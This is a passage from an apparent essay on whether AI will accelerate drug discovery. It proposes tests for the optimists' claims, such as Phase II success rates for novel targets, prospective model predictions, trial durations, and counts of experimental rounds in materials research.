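Three lessons from drug development apply almost everywhere: speeding up one step does not speed up the others, searching harder against a poor test yields more false leads, and some things can be learned only from earlier results. Production can add a longer delay in other fields than it does for drugs. Once chemists know how to make a tablet, a company can usually produce millions of them fairly cheaply. A new weapon or machine gives little material power until someone has the factories, energy and raw materials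 to make it in large numbers.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Drug approvals will be slow to show whether a more capable designer speeds up drug development. A drug designed with a system released in 2026 might enter trials in 2027 or 2028. At the usual pace, its Phase II results would arrive in about 2032 or 2033 and its approval in about 2035. Either a shortage of such approvals in 2030 or a flood of new candidates would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the optimists are right.

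Phase II results for previously untried targets would be more informative. If, across a few hundred programmes, AI-chosen drugs for such targets clearly passed more often than similar drugs from human teams, the main objection to rapid progress would be much weaker. If the number of candidates multiplied but their Phase II success rate stayed the same, Scannell's comparison with mass screening would look right.

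Evidence of better laboratory models could appear sooner. A system could use a new test to predict how drugs already in trials would perform, and publish those predictions before anyone knew the results. Repeated success across different diseases would show that the system had raised predictive validity and not just throughput. According to Shaywitz, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* distinguishes validating a model from validating the process that uses it. Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy can lead to very different decisions, so it also matters whether the predictions led teams to stop weak projects or choose better compounds.

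The length of trials would test Amodei's other claim. If several new drugs for common diseases that progress slowly each went from first human dose to approval within two years on solid evidence, that would be hard to reconcile with the case for delay. Fast approval of another Covid-19 vaccine or leukaemia drug would be weaker evidence against it, because the same conditions have produced fast results before.

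Human teams and AI systems could be compared most quickly and cleanly outside medicine, where the work doesn't involve patients or regulators. Researchers could give both the same physical problem, such as finding a better battery material, and count how many rounds of experiments each needed. OpenAI reports that automated laboratories can already cut a cycle of designing, making and testing from months to days. If the AI systems needed nearly as many rounds as the people, their advantage would come mostly from faster cycles, and it would shrink in fields where natural processes limit how fast experiments can run. If they needed a tenth as many, even slow fields could speed up considerably.
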